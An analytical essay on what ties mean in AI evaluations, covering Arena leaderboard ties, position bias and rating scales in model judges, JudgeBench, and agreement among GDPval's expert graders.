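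Arena calls a model's range of possible ranks its rank spread. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose entire score range, including the margin of error, lies above this model's range. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit lies above this model's lower limit. The fourth-placed model in the snapshot scored 1507, give or take 6 points, so its true score could plausibly lie between 1501 and 1513. Its best possible rank is third, because two models' ranges lie entirely above its own, and its worst is tenth.

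Arena's tie rule is generous because it counts two models as tied when their rank spreads overlap, even if their plausible scores don't. The leader's rank spread runs from first to third and the fourth-placed model's from third to tenth. They are tied because both spreads include third place, although the leader's plausible scores start at 1516 and the other model's stop at 1513. Seven models tie with the leader under this rule, but only two of them have plausible scores that overlap the leader's.

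Shared ranks also depend on the number of votes. The leader had 4,273 votes and a margin of error of 10 points either way, while the model in sixth place had 84,375 votes and a margin of 3. A new model can share its rank with many others because few people have compared it yet. Even among these tied models, voters usually picked a winner.

Ties make the scores look somewhat closer. The Google model with 62,675 votes was 29 points behind the leader on the ordinary leaderboard and 36 points behind when Arena left out ties. This difference is roughly what one would expect if about a quarter of the votes were ties, counted as half a win for each side, but the margins of error are wide enough that the match could be partly luck.

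The reverse effect, from closer scores to more ties, is weak. If equally strong models tie a third of the time, Davidson's model predicts a tie rate of 32% for models 100 points apart and 30% for models 200 points apart. Rao and Kupper's model predicts 31% and 25%. So if two models started 100 points apart and became equal, their tie rate should rise by only one or two percentage points. A surge in ties would therefore need some explanation other than convergence on the leaderboard.

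### What makes voters declare a tie

Tang and colleagues looked for that explanation in the questions. They used about 106,000 Arena votes on text models, 24,000 on models that search the web and 30,000 on models that interpret images. The text votes date from June to August 2024. The search votes come from March to May 2025, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026). In each of the three sets, 30–40% of the votes were draws, which is high enough to suggest that the draws include both-bad votes.

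Tang and colleagues' main experiment tests whether draws help predict later votes. A program goes through the votes in order, using the two models' current ratings to predict a win for one side or a draw, then updating the ratings after each vote. It predicts a draw whenever the models' expected chances of winning are close enough, with the cutoff chosen on the first 5% of the votes. They ran the test with four rating systems: Elo and Glicko-2, which come from chess; TrueSkill, which Microsoft designed to match players on Xbox; and a version of the Bradley–Terry model that updates after each vote.

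They then ran the program again without updating the ratings after a draw. It still had to predict draws, and it kept the cutoff that suited the original version, so the test did not favor the change. Accuracy nevertheless improved with all four systems, by a relative average of 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. On the search votes, for instance, Bradley–Terry's accuracy rose from 46.28% to 47.29%.

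Tang and colleagues tested whether the ratings improved merely because they were updated less often. When they skipped an equal number of updates at random, accuracy barely changed. They also tried a range of cutoffs to check whether the program was predicting winners better only by predicting draws worse. Ignoring draws gave a better trade-off across the range.

The gain of about one correct prediction in a hundred is real but small, which fits the earlier finding that rankings hardly depend on how ties are handled. It shows that a tie is weak evidence of which model will win next time, though voters may still have been right to call the two answers equal. Two models can give equally good answers to "What is the capital of France?" and differ greatly on a question about tax law.

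In the second part of their study, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the questions from 3,000 text battles for difficulty and subjectivity, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions as on others, and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The researchers suggest that models often arrive at the same answer to an objective question. The most subjective questions produced fewer draws than average, and the ratings in between made no clear difference.

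Across all 106,000 text battles, draws were about equally common whatever the rating gap between the models, except in the most unequal tenth of battles, where they were 0.89 to 0.96 times as likely. Tang and colleagues take this as further evidence that draws do not indicate equal ability. But Davidson's model predicts a ratio of 0.90 for a gap of 200 points, so the draw rate might also be nearly constant if draws did depend on relative strength in the way his formula assumes. The result counts more heavily against Rao and Kupper's model, which predicts 0.75.

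The study weakens the warning-sign argument because it supports a task ceiling, one of the rival explanations that premise 2 has to exclude. As models improve, more of the questions people ordinarily ask may reach that ceiling, which would make ties more common. The extra ties in these data were on easy questions, not on the hard ones, whose answers an ordinary visitor would struggle most to check. This is some evidence against judge limits as the main source of ties on Arena, but not strong evidence, because a judge limit does not always produce ties.

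The study covers only models from 2024 and early 2025, and its result for easy questions rests on a small sample that an AI model rated. Pooling the two kinds of tie probably understates that result. In the log that Chen and colleagues used, 14.7% of votes on easy English prompts were both-bad, compared with 17.2% on English prompts generally. If the same pattern holds in the later data, the increase in plain ties on easy questions must be larger than the pooled figure suggests. Most importantly, Tang and colleagues did not look at change over time. Their results suggest why ties might rise, but do not show that easy questions have become more common or that newer models tie on them more often.

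Similar answers also produce ties. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, compared pairs of related models with unrelated pairs in the 2023–2024 log. Two versions of the same model tied in 44% of votes, two sizes of the same generation in 43%, and unrelated models in 35%. These figures apparently include both-bad votes. The difference mostly remained when they compared pairs with similar gaps in score. Pairs whose answers used more similar wording also tied more often.

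Yet when voters did choose between related models, they favored the stronger one more heavily than the scores implied. Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against other opponents implied 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that people compare near-copies on the few details in which they differ, so random variation in taste affects the votes less. They cannot rule out other causes, such as groups of voters with different tastes. Some of the extra ties may have occurred because both models failed in the same way.

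The threshold model would explain both effects if voters' perceptions are less noisy when they compare near-copies. If AI companies' models are starting to write more alike, tie rates could rise even as voters' choices become more reliable. An evaluator who sees more ties on Arena should therefore check how the non-tied votes split before attributing the ties to unreliable voters.

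## Model judges tested on answers of similar quality

On Arena, nobody knows which answer was really better, so a tie could mean that the voter overlooked a difference or correctly saw none. Researchers can tell the two apart by testing judges on pairs for which they already know the better answer. They can then count every tie as a miss, and they can also count the cases where the judge picks the worse answer, which they can't identify from votes alone. The test is stronger evidence when the labels come from an answer key to a mathematics problem than when they come from another model's opinion.

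### Search results with known grades

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* describes such a test with four small open models as judges: Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B. The passages came from the 2019 and 2020 rounds of a search competition, where human assessors had graded them from 0 to 3 for how well they answered a query. For each query, the researchers sorted the passages into best, acceptable and unacceptable, and sampled 20 pairs from each combination of two classes. Each judge compared every pair in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. If it picked different passages in the two orders, the researchers recorded a tie.

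The judges preferred the better passage in both orders on 50% to 61% of pairs and the worse passage in both orders on only 4% to 10%. The remaining pairs were ties, with published rates between 24% and 45%. The 24% figure is probably a misprint for 30%, because that judge's outcomes otherwise add up to 94%. When the judges chose the same passage in both orders, they were right 85% to 93% of the time, so their failures were mostly ties rather than preferences for the worse passage.

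The judges tied more often as the passages' grades got closer, as one would expect of judges at the limit of what they can distinguish. But they also tied on nearly a third of the pairs that compared a best passage with an unacceptable one, where the difference should have been obvious.

The judges seem to have produced these ties by favoring the passage in a particular position, not by guessing. A judge that flips a coin each time will contradict itself on half of its pairs and pick the wrong passage twice on a quarter of them. If coin flips had produced Qwen's 45% tie rate on the 2019 queries, it should also have been consistently wrong on about 23% of pairs. It was consistently wrong on only 4%, so most of its ties must have come from position bias. The judges' confidence didn't help identify the ties. On about 75% of the tied pairs, the judge gave more than 95% probability to its choice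 in both orders, although the two choices conflicted.

Another experiment in the same study suggests why judges can grade a poor passage as highly as an excellent one. The researchers added a single sentence to passages that humans and judges had graded as irrelevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version added the query itself, which contains no information. Gemma then graded most of these passages as perfectly relevant, while Mistral and Qwen made this mistake less often. Another version added a sentence that answered the question without using its words, and these passages rarely got the top grade. Judges that rely on matching words will barely distinguish a passage that answers a question from one that only repeats it.

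The study is good evidence that model judges have a limit, but it tested only models far smaller than the ones developers now use as judges, and it used one style of prompt. The human grades may also contain errors, particularly in separating the best answers from acceptable ones, so a few of the judgments counted as misses may have been reasonable.

### Why close pairs flip with the order

The researchers interpret a contradiction as a failure to see the difference in quality. This is too strong, as a formula in *The Format is the Filter* (2026) makes clear. Suppose that a judge can call either answer much better or slightly better, or declare a tie, and that we write these verdicts as numbers from +2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). Let $q$ be the judge's preference for one particular answer and $b$ its preference for whatever comes first. With that answer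 in first place, the verdict is $q + b$. With the order swapped, it is $-q + b$. We can therefore recover both from the two verdicts:

$$q = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{v_1 + v_2}{2}.$$

If the judge calls the answer shown first much better in one order ($v_1 = 2$) and slightly better in the other ($v_2 = 1$), then $q = 0.5$ and $b = 1.5$. The judge leans toward one answer, but its position bias is three times as strong as that preference. A forced choice would record only that it picked the answer shown first both times.

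A forced choice flips whenever the position bias is larger than the preference ($|b| > |q|$). The position bias therefore has the same effect as the tie threshold in the threshold model, and a near-tie flips because its $q$ is small. If a new model or prompt reduces the position bias, the tie rate under the swapping rule can fall even if the judge gets no better at assessing quality.

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) reports that GPT-4's verdicts often changed with the order of the two answers when its scores for them were within a point of each other, and were fairly stable when the scores differed by three points or more. Because the gap comes from GPT-4's own scores, the result shows that its verdicts are unstable on pairs it scores similarly, which may not be the pairs that are actually similar in quality.

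Position bias can influence a judge's verdicts more than anything else does. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25% of 1,120 answer pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen-3-4B and 76% for Llama3-8B. Llama3-8B's rate is higher than that of a judge that picks the first answer, the second answer or a tie at random without favoring either position, which would be inconsistent at most two-thirds of the time.

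The layout of the prompt also affects judges' choices. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, four model judges compared summaries of 200 newspaper articles about science, with each summary trimmed to about a tenth of the article's length. When the article came before the two summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. When the article came after them, these figures were 7% and 26%. The judge tended to pick the summary next to the article. Moving the article from before the summaries to after them reduced the share of flipped pairs from 53% to 33%.

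In this study, flips did little to identify the pairs that were hardest to separate. On a measure of similarity in meaning where 1 is identical, flipped pairs averaged 0.876 and consistent pairs 0.868. The gap may be small because all the summaries were near-paraphrases of one another. When judges had the option to answer "Equal", there was a larger gap between pairs they called "Equal" in both orders, which averaged 0.893, and pairs with a winner named in both orders, which averaged 0.865.

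Adding "Equal" to the ordinary prompt reduced outright reversals in seven of eight settings, but the total share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts rose in six, because judges often answered "Equal" in one order and named a winner in the other. A tie option therefore does not simply turn hidden near-ties into declared ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never chose "Equal", but with the article first, adding the option still raised its share of inconsistent verdicts from 53% to 70%.

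The researchers got better results by having the judge first write an analysis of each summary and then compare them on one criterion at a time, such as fluency or informativeness. Judges forced to choose named the same winner in both orders on 37% to 73% of pairs. When they could also answer "Equal", they named the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29% of pairs and declared a tie in both orders on 51% to 67%. Many pairs that had a stable winner under forced choice therefore became stable ties when "Equal" was allowed. The tie rates above 50% thus depended heavily on the procedure. The study had no human verdicts, so it is unknown whether they also reflect summaries of equal quality.

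### Repeated runs and rounded scores

Another way to look for near-ties is to rerun the judge without changing anything. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* reports how often each of 12 judges gave its most common score when it scored the same answer ten times, at a setting that lets its output vary. The most consistent judges, such as Qwen2.5 70B, did so 70% to 80% of the time. Prometheus-v2 7B, a model trained specifically to judge, and Llama 8B did so only 40% to 50% of the time. Because most scores fall on a few values near the top of the scale, a one-point change is often enough to create or break a tie.

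Judges in the same study scored answers on a scale of 1 to 5 and again on a scale of 1 to 10. The finer scale should break some ties, and since each pair has a preferred answer, we can check whether the judges broke them correctly. GPT-4 provided the preferences, so "correctly" means in agreement with another model.

| Judge | Scale | Right | Tied | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
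| Llama 70B | 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

With the finer scale, Llama's tie rate fell by about 15 percentage points, and 11 of those points became correct choices. Some of its earlier ties had therefore been real preferences that the coarse scale rounded away. InternLM's tie rate fell by 35 points, but these split evenly between right and wrong choices, as they would if it had guessed at random. Judged by tie rates alone, the finer scale would seem to have helped InternLM more.

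A judge's internal probabilities can hold still more detail than the single score it writes down. To use that detail, the researchers averaged all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. Across ten sets of labeled pairs, this raised Llama 3.3 70B's average accuracy from 76%, with ties broken at random, to 80%. But it lowered Qwen3 14B's from 74% to 64%, so the extra detail isn't always reliable.

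Repeated runs can also miss bias, because a biased judge can make the same mistake every time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges in March and April 2026, with randomness set to the minimum. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of those they ran several times, with a reliability score of 0.992 out of 1 on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human verdicts. Yet it changed 19% of its verdicts there when the answers swapped places, which rerunning it in one order would not have revealed.

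For the same reason, a majority vote among repeated runs adds little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of the pairs in LLMBar, a benchmark that includes answers designed to mislead judges. A majority vote raised this to 47.5% with three runs and 48.2% with five. The correlation between the errors of different runs was at least 0.94, so the extra runs mostly repeated the first run's errors.

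### Close systems on a leaderboard

A judge that is unreliable on single pairs of answers may still rank systems well, because errors can average out over many questions. Developers therefore often validate an automatic evaluation by comparing its ranking of many AI systems with Arena's. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Progress Illusion* that these validations mostly involve systems of very different ability, while developers use the evaluations to compare similar ones, such as two versions of one model with different training.

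They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if both rankings put every pair of systems in the same order, 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They calculated it first for all pairs, then for only the pairs whose automatic scores differed by no more than a small margin, chosen to match the typical improvement that recent papers reported.

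| Evaluation | τ, all pairs | Margin for close pairs | τ, close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 0.869 | 2 points | 0.196 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 2 points | 0.319 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 2 points | 0.207 |
| MT-Bench | 0.788 | 0.5 points | 0.349 |

If we ignore exact ties, a τ of 0.869 means the evaluation and Arena agree on about 93% of pairs, and a τ of 0.196 means they agree on about 60%. For the length-corrected AlpacaEval, agreement rises to about 76% for pairs within five points of each other and 87% for pairs within ten. A two-point lead on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence that people would prefer the leading system.

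It is less clear that the judge is the cause. AlpacaEval has a model judge compare each system's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed reference model, and reports how often the system wins. A win rate of 30% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a two-point gap between systems could come from the choice of prompts, even with a perfect judge. In that case the systems are statistically tied, and more prompts would help separate them. Arena's ranking is also least certain for closely matched systems, which limits how well any evaluation can agree with it. The test also defines closeness by the evaluation's own scores, so it selects the pairs that the evaluation distinguishes least.

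The choice of reference model also matters. If the reference is far stronger than two test systems, both lose nearly every comparison and the judge cannot show which is better. Xu, Gaur and colleagues found this effect in human votes too. When they ranked systems only by their results against one opponent, the correlation (τ) with Arena's full ranking was between 0.40 and 0.58, depending on the opponent. The correlation was lowest for the GPT-4 version that AlpacaEval uses as its reference, although that model was the best opponent for separating systems in the top quarter.

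Using several references seems to help. WildBench, another automatic evaluation, averages each system's results against three models of different strength. For pairs of systems within two points of each other, its τ was 0.455 with all three references and zero or negative with any one alone. These figures are rough because they come from only 21 systems. But τ improved without a change of judge, which suggests that the matchups caused at least some of the lost discrimination.

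### Summaries with full marks

A judge that scores answers one at a time can stop ranking systems simply by giving them all full marks. In Fahimi and colleagues' tests on contract summaries, eight models had almost identical hallucination scores. They found the same with five models on public benchmarks of scientific papers, government reports and patents, where every model's average hallucination score was at least 9.97 out of 10. On a broader quality score, the best and worst models were never more than about 0.4 points apart. Scores from a pipeline that covered ten languages were just as close together.

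The models may have invented very little, in which case the scores were correct and the task had reached its ceiling. The researchers did not have people check the summaries for invented content, so the scores alone cannot rule this out.

Their proposed replacement, the Semantic Scaffold, changes what the judge looks for. Before seeing any summary, GPT-4.1 lists the facts in the source document, the questions it answers, and the details of the people, companies and other things it mentions. It labels each fact and question as a main point or a supporting detail. GPT-4.1 then checks which items on the list each summary preserves. The score for facts is

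$$\frac{m}{M}\left(1 - \frac{s}{S}\right),$$

where $M$ and $S$ are the numbers of main and supporting facts on the list, and $m$ and $s$ are the numbers that the summary keeps. In one example, the source is a page of camera settings with four main facts and three supporting ones. A summary that keeps two main facts and one supporting fact scores $\frac{2}{4} \times (1 - \frac{1}{3}) = 0.33$. A summary that keeps every fact scores zero, because the formula treats supporting details as clutter.

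On the contracts, the best and worst models' scores differed by 0.34 for facts and 0.48 for questions, while their hallucination scores barely differed. Fahimi and colleagues conclude that the new scores still distinguish models where the old ones no longer do.

The published scores support a more modest conclusion, which is that the new method spread the models further apart and showed which facts were missing, but hardly changed their order on the contracts. The ordinary judge also scored each summary for completeness, and those scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.89. They put the eight models in the same order as the new fact and question scores, except that two models tie on the new scores after rounding. GPT-4.1-mini came first and GPT-4o last on all of them. So the ordinary judge could still rank these models by how complete their summaries were.

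A wider spread also does not prove that the ranking is better. Fahimi and colleagues did not compare the new scores with human preferences, and they list that comparison as the next step. GPT-4.1 both writes the list and marks the summaries, so an error in its reading of the document will affect every model's score.

In another of their experiments, a nearly constant score began to vary for the wrong reason. When models had to summarize several related documents in 100 words, hallucination scores dropped from almost 10 to between 3.6 and 7.0. The researchers found that the judge was treating omitted details as invented ones, so the more varied scores no longer measured hallucination.

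### Harder pairs and newer judges

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built *JudgeBench* from deliberately difficult pairs of answers, labelled using an answer key. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding several times each, and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. Each of the 350 pairs has one correct and one incorrect answer, both by GPT-4o, so the judge can't rely much on differences in style.

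The judge sees each pair in both orders. A win in one order and a tie in the other counts as a win, while two ties or a contradiction count as an error. Under this rule GPT-4o scored 56.6%, and the best judge in the original tests, OpenAI's o3-mini with its highest reasoning setting, scored 80.9%. A judge that flipped a new coin for each order would be right both times on only 25% of pairs. Tan and colleagues instead put random guessing at 50% and describe GPT-4o as barely better than that. Measured against 25%, GPT-4o was well above chance, though still far from a dependable judge of these answers.

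Judges often made a different kind of error here than with the search results. *JudgePanel* (2026) reports how often a 70-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 kept the same verdict when the order of the answers was swapped, and how often it was right in both orders. The remaining outcomes can be calculated by subtraction. RewardBench, in the table below, is an older and easier set of labeled pairs.

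| Judge | Material | Right in both orders | Changed with the order | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 2019 search passages | 51% | 45% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | RewardBench | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | JudgeBench | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| A coin flip each time | Any | 25% | 50% | 25% |

On JudgeBench, DeepSeek-R1-70B consistently preferred the incorrect answer on about a fifth of the pairs. Its tie rate under the swapping rule was well below Qwen's on the search passages, but it made nearly five times as many confident mistakes. The comparison is loose because the judges and materials differ, but it shows that a lower tie rate can go with more harmful errors. A judge may choose a long solution that contains subtle mistakes, whereas a vague passage may only lead to a tie.

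Tan and colleagues also asked whether judging is easier than solving. GPT-4o scored 54.6% when solving the questions and 56.6% when judging answers to them. It judged better than it solved in mathematics (75.0% against 58.9%) but worse in coding (59.5% against 73.8%). The similar overall scores suggest that a model can judge answers only about as well as it can solve the questions itself, at least when it has no answer key.

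Newer models do much better on these pairs. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the answer key on 96.4% of JudgeBench pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 on 95.6%. Their scoring is more lenient because it uses a single verdict per pair, but GPT-4o scores only 66.7% under it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also changed only about 2% of their JudgeBench verdicts when the answers were swapped, compared with 38% for GPT-4o-mini. Most judges flipped more often on JudgeBench than on the easier MT-Bench, but these two flipped less often.

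Whether model judges appear to be improving depends on the test. The successive OpenAI models GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 67%, 75% and 81% on JudgeBench, but all scored between 83% and 84% on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences. Someone who looked only at MT-Bench might think that judges had stopped improving in 2024.

Upgrading the judge does not always help either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tests Qwen3 models of increasing size and successive releases of MiniMax-M2 as judges on four datasets. Of 18 comparisons between one model and the next, only two showed a gain that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, both from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B. No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before. Across the eight judges, those with higher accuracy on LLMBar also flipped their verdicts less often, with a correlation of −0.96.

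The best judges have improved a great deal on a fixed set of answers, the opposite of what the warning-sign argument predicts. But JudgeBench's answers all come from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, while today's judges have to grade answers from current models. Tan and colleagues also built a second set of 270 pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the stronger model. GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge slipped from 56.6% on the first set to 53.9% on the second. Claude's fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, partly because the second set contains only questions on which Claude was unreliable.

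To find out whether judges are falling behind, researchers would have to rebuild such a test for each generation of models and test judges of the same generation on it. The JudgeBench method allows this wherever an answer key exists. Legal memos and business plans have no answer key, so an expert has to label the better answer.

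## Expert graders comparing AI work with professional work

OpenAI uses expert judges in GDPval, a test of how well AI does professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks and produced the work that AI models have to match. OpenAI has publicly released 220 of the tasks, which take a professional nearly seven hours on average.

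Other people in the same occupation then compare the AI's work with the professional's, without labels showing which is which. They rate the AI's work as better, as good or worse, which counts as a win, a tie or a loss for the model. Each comparison takes over an hour. In the first round, every model attempted each public task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The graders may sometimes have guessed which work came from an AI, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

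The best model in that round, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

### What 71% agreement means

To measure how often graders agree, Patwardhan and colleagues code a loss for the model as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win as 1. If two graders give the same piece of work the verdicts $H_1$ and $H_2$, their agreement is

$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|.$$

Agreement between two graders scores 1 if their verdicts are identical, 0.5 if one picks a win and the other a tie, and 0 if one picks a win and the other a loss. By this measure, experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. OpenAI's automated grader, built on GPT-5, agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, which the paper describes as only 5% below the human level.

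These figures are less impressive when compared with what careless graders would score. If two graders choose at random among the three verdicts, there are nine equally likely combinations, of which three are identical, four differ by half a point and two are opposite. Average agreement is therefore $(3 + 4 \times 0.5)/9$, or 55.6%. A grader who always says "tie" gets half credit for every win or loss and full credit for every tie, and so scores at least 50%, or 60% if the other grader ties a fifth of the time. The experts scored about 15 points higher than the random graders, and the automated grader about 10 points higher, only two-thirds of the experts' improvement.

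Agreement also rises when one side usually wins. The table shows how often two graders would agree if their verdicts were unrelated but each favored the model as often as the real experts did. The last column is for a grader who always prefers the professional's work. For simplicity, the calculation counts ties as wins.

| Model | Wins or ties | Agreement between unrelated graders | Agreement if one always picks the professional |
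|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 78% | 88% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 59% | 71% |
| o3 | 35.2% | 54% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 52% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | 50% | 52% |

Averaged over these five models, a grader who always picked the professional would agree with the experts about 67% of the time, slightly more than the automated grader's 66%. The comparison is rough, because the automated grader's average covers other models too and leaves out 12 tasks it could not grade reliably. Always picking the professional would also be useless for grading, since every model would score zero. But a 66% agreement rate is not enough to show that an automated grader can stand in for an expert.

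Patwardhan and colleagues report that agreement was highest for the less capable models. They say this is because weaker work is easier to tell apart from a professional's and graders are less likely to prefer it. The second reason is enough to produce the pattern. Graders whose choices were unrelated would agree by chance on 78% of GPT-4o's comparisons but only 50% of Claude's. Falling agreement on stronger models therefore does not by itself show that experts are reaching the limit of their ability to tell the work apart.

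The automated grader also agreed with experts less often when grading work by capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to models' tendency to favor their own answers. OpenAI calls the grader less reliable than experts and does not use it to replace them (*Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*, 2025).

### Expert limits or differences in taste

When two experts disagree, one may have missed something, or the two pieces of work may be equally valuable and the experts may have different tastes. The agreement rate can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose one piece of work is always better and each expert independently identifies it 82% of the time. Ignoring ties, two experts would agree on about 71% of pairs. They would also agree on 71% if the choice were obvious to everyone in 42% of pairs and a matter of taste in the rest, with experts split evenly.

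Whether experts disagree because they make mistakes or because their tastes differ matters for oversight. If they make independent mistakes, a majority vote of three would be correct about 92% of the time. If their tastes differ, there is nothing to correct. Three graders are too few to distinguish the two explanations, because they would be unanimous on 56% of pairs under either one. Nine graders would be unanimous on 17% of pairs if experts make mistakes and on 42% if their tastes differ.

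OpenAI asked other experts to re-rate GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's. In 23% of these second ratings, the expert preferred GPT-5's work. In about 29%, the expert called it bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% where it would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use. In nearly half, the expert called it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. Many losses were therefore between two usable pieces of work, where small differences or personal taste could easily decide the result.

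The graders' written reasons support the same conclusion. In a later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues used a model to sort these reasons into seven specific faults, such as missing content, broken formatting and factual errors. These faults account for 18% of GPT-5's comparisons, but GPT-5 lost about 61%. Graders may have explained some of the remaining losses vaguely, but many probably involved no single obvious fault.

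This supports the taste explanation for a good share of the disagreements, but it is much weaker evidence that experts catch serious errors. The second review covered only work that had lost, so it would have missed a dangerous mistake in work the first expert preferred. Graders cited factual errors in 2.2% of GPT-5's comparisons and broken formatting in 5.1%. Factual errors may have been rarer, but they are also harder to find. Anyone can see a black square in a PDF, while finding a wrong figure in a financial model may mean redoing the calculation.

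Visible polish affects the verdicts. When OpenAI prompted GPT-5 to check its files for formatting problems, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Formatting is part of professional work, so the improvement was partly deserved. To learn what experts miss, evaluators could plant errors in otherwise good work and count how many the experts find. When machine translation seemed to match human translators, critics objected that the judges had overlooked real differences. Claims that AI has reached parity with professionals are open to the same objection unless evaluators run such a test.

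### How combining ratings hides disagreement

Researchers often combine several people's verdicts into one label, which can make a disagreement look like a tie. If one expert prefers the AI's work and another prefers the professional's, their average on GDPval's scale is 0.5, the same as if both had declared a tie.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found on three sets of software tasks that combined labels can also make model judges look better than they are. Earlier researchers had used the median of three to nine people's ratings as the correct answer for each item. They compared how closely a model judge matched this median with how closely people matched one another. This comparison is unfair to the people because a median smooths out individual quirks, which makes it a steadier target than another person's rating.

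He and colleagues made the comparison fairer by holding out one person at a time and measuring how well that person matched the median of the others. In the table, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would produce. The ratings, from 0 to 4, measure how well a commit message, a programmer's note about a change to the code, explains the reason for the change. Contested messages are those whose highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart.

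| Task | Model judge | Person with person | Model with median | Person with median of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code readability | Mistral Large | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Commit messages, all | GPT-4 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Commit messages, contested | GPT-4 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The model appears to beat people in all three rows under the unfair comparison. Under the fair one, it falls behind in the first two, and its lead on contested messages shrinks from 0.24 to 0.06. None of the three differences under the fair comparison is statistically significant.

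Selecting contested items also makes an AI judge look better than it is compared with people. On summaries of code that three people had rated very differently, GPT-4-turbo matched the median far better than the people matched one another. In a repeat of the test, He and colleagues put a person in the model's place and used only the other two people's ratings to decide which summaries were contested. That person also seemed to have a large lead, of 0.48 for summaries of Java code and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was only 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python. If researchers choose items because two people disagree about them, those two will look unreliable, and almost any third rater will look better.

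More recent models did not reliably improve on the old judges. He and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, along with two methods that combine the verdicts of several AI agents. Each was better than the best judge from the original studies at matching the median on at most four of nine measures. The three models used prompts that the earlier researchers had selected for older models, which may have held them back. Still, newer judges' large gains on questions with an answer key do not seem to carry over to matching people's opinions of software.

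GDPval avoids the first illusion because it compares individual verdicts, both among experts and between experts and the automated grader, so the 5-point gap is a fair comparison in that respect. But the averages mix clear cases with contested ones, so the automated grader might do well on the clear cases and badly on the contested ones, where a second opinion would be most useful.

### Where the growth in wins and ties came from

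GDPval's usual headline figure combines wins and ties. A year of rapid improvement in that figure could therefore mean that experts increasingly prefer AI work, or that they increasingly can't choose between it and professional work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives enough detail to separate wins from ties for three models.

| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Model's share of decisive verdicts |
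|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% | 70% |

The headline figure rose by 32 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking, and more than half of that rise came from ties. The tie share grew more than sixfold in a few months, a much clearer increase than any in the Arena figures.

The models getting closer to professional quality can't easily explain the rise in ties. GPT-5 won 37% of decisive verdicts and GPT-5.2 Thinking won 63%, so they were about equally far from the professionals, in opposite directions. In the threshold model, the tie rate depends on the size of the gap and not on which side is ahead, so the two should have tied about equally often. Fitting that model to the results gives a tie threshold of 0.04 for GPT-5 and 0.28 for GPT-5.2 Thinking, in units of the graders'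 noise. With a threshold of 0.04, even work of equal quality would tie only 3.5% of the time.

For the same reason, experts who overlooked a real difference in quality would still rarely declare a tie at the old threshold, even though the work seemed equal to them. The graders must have become more willing to call ties or more consistent in their perceptions. The AI's work may have come to resemble the professionals' more closely, which would make comparisons less noisy, as seems to happen with related models on Arena. OpenAI may also have used different graders or changed the grading form.

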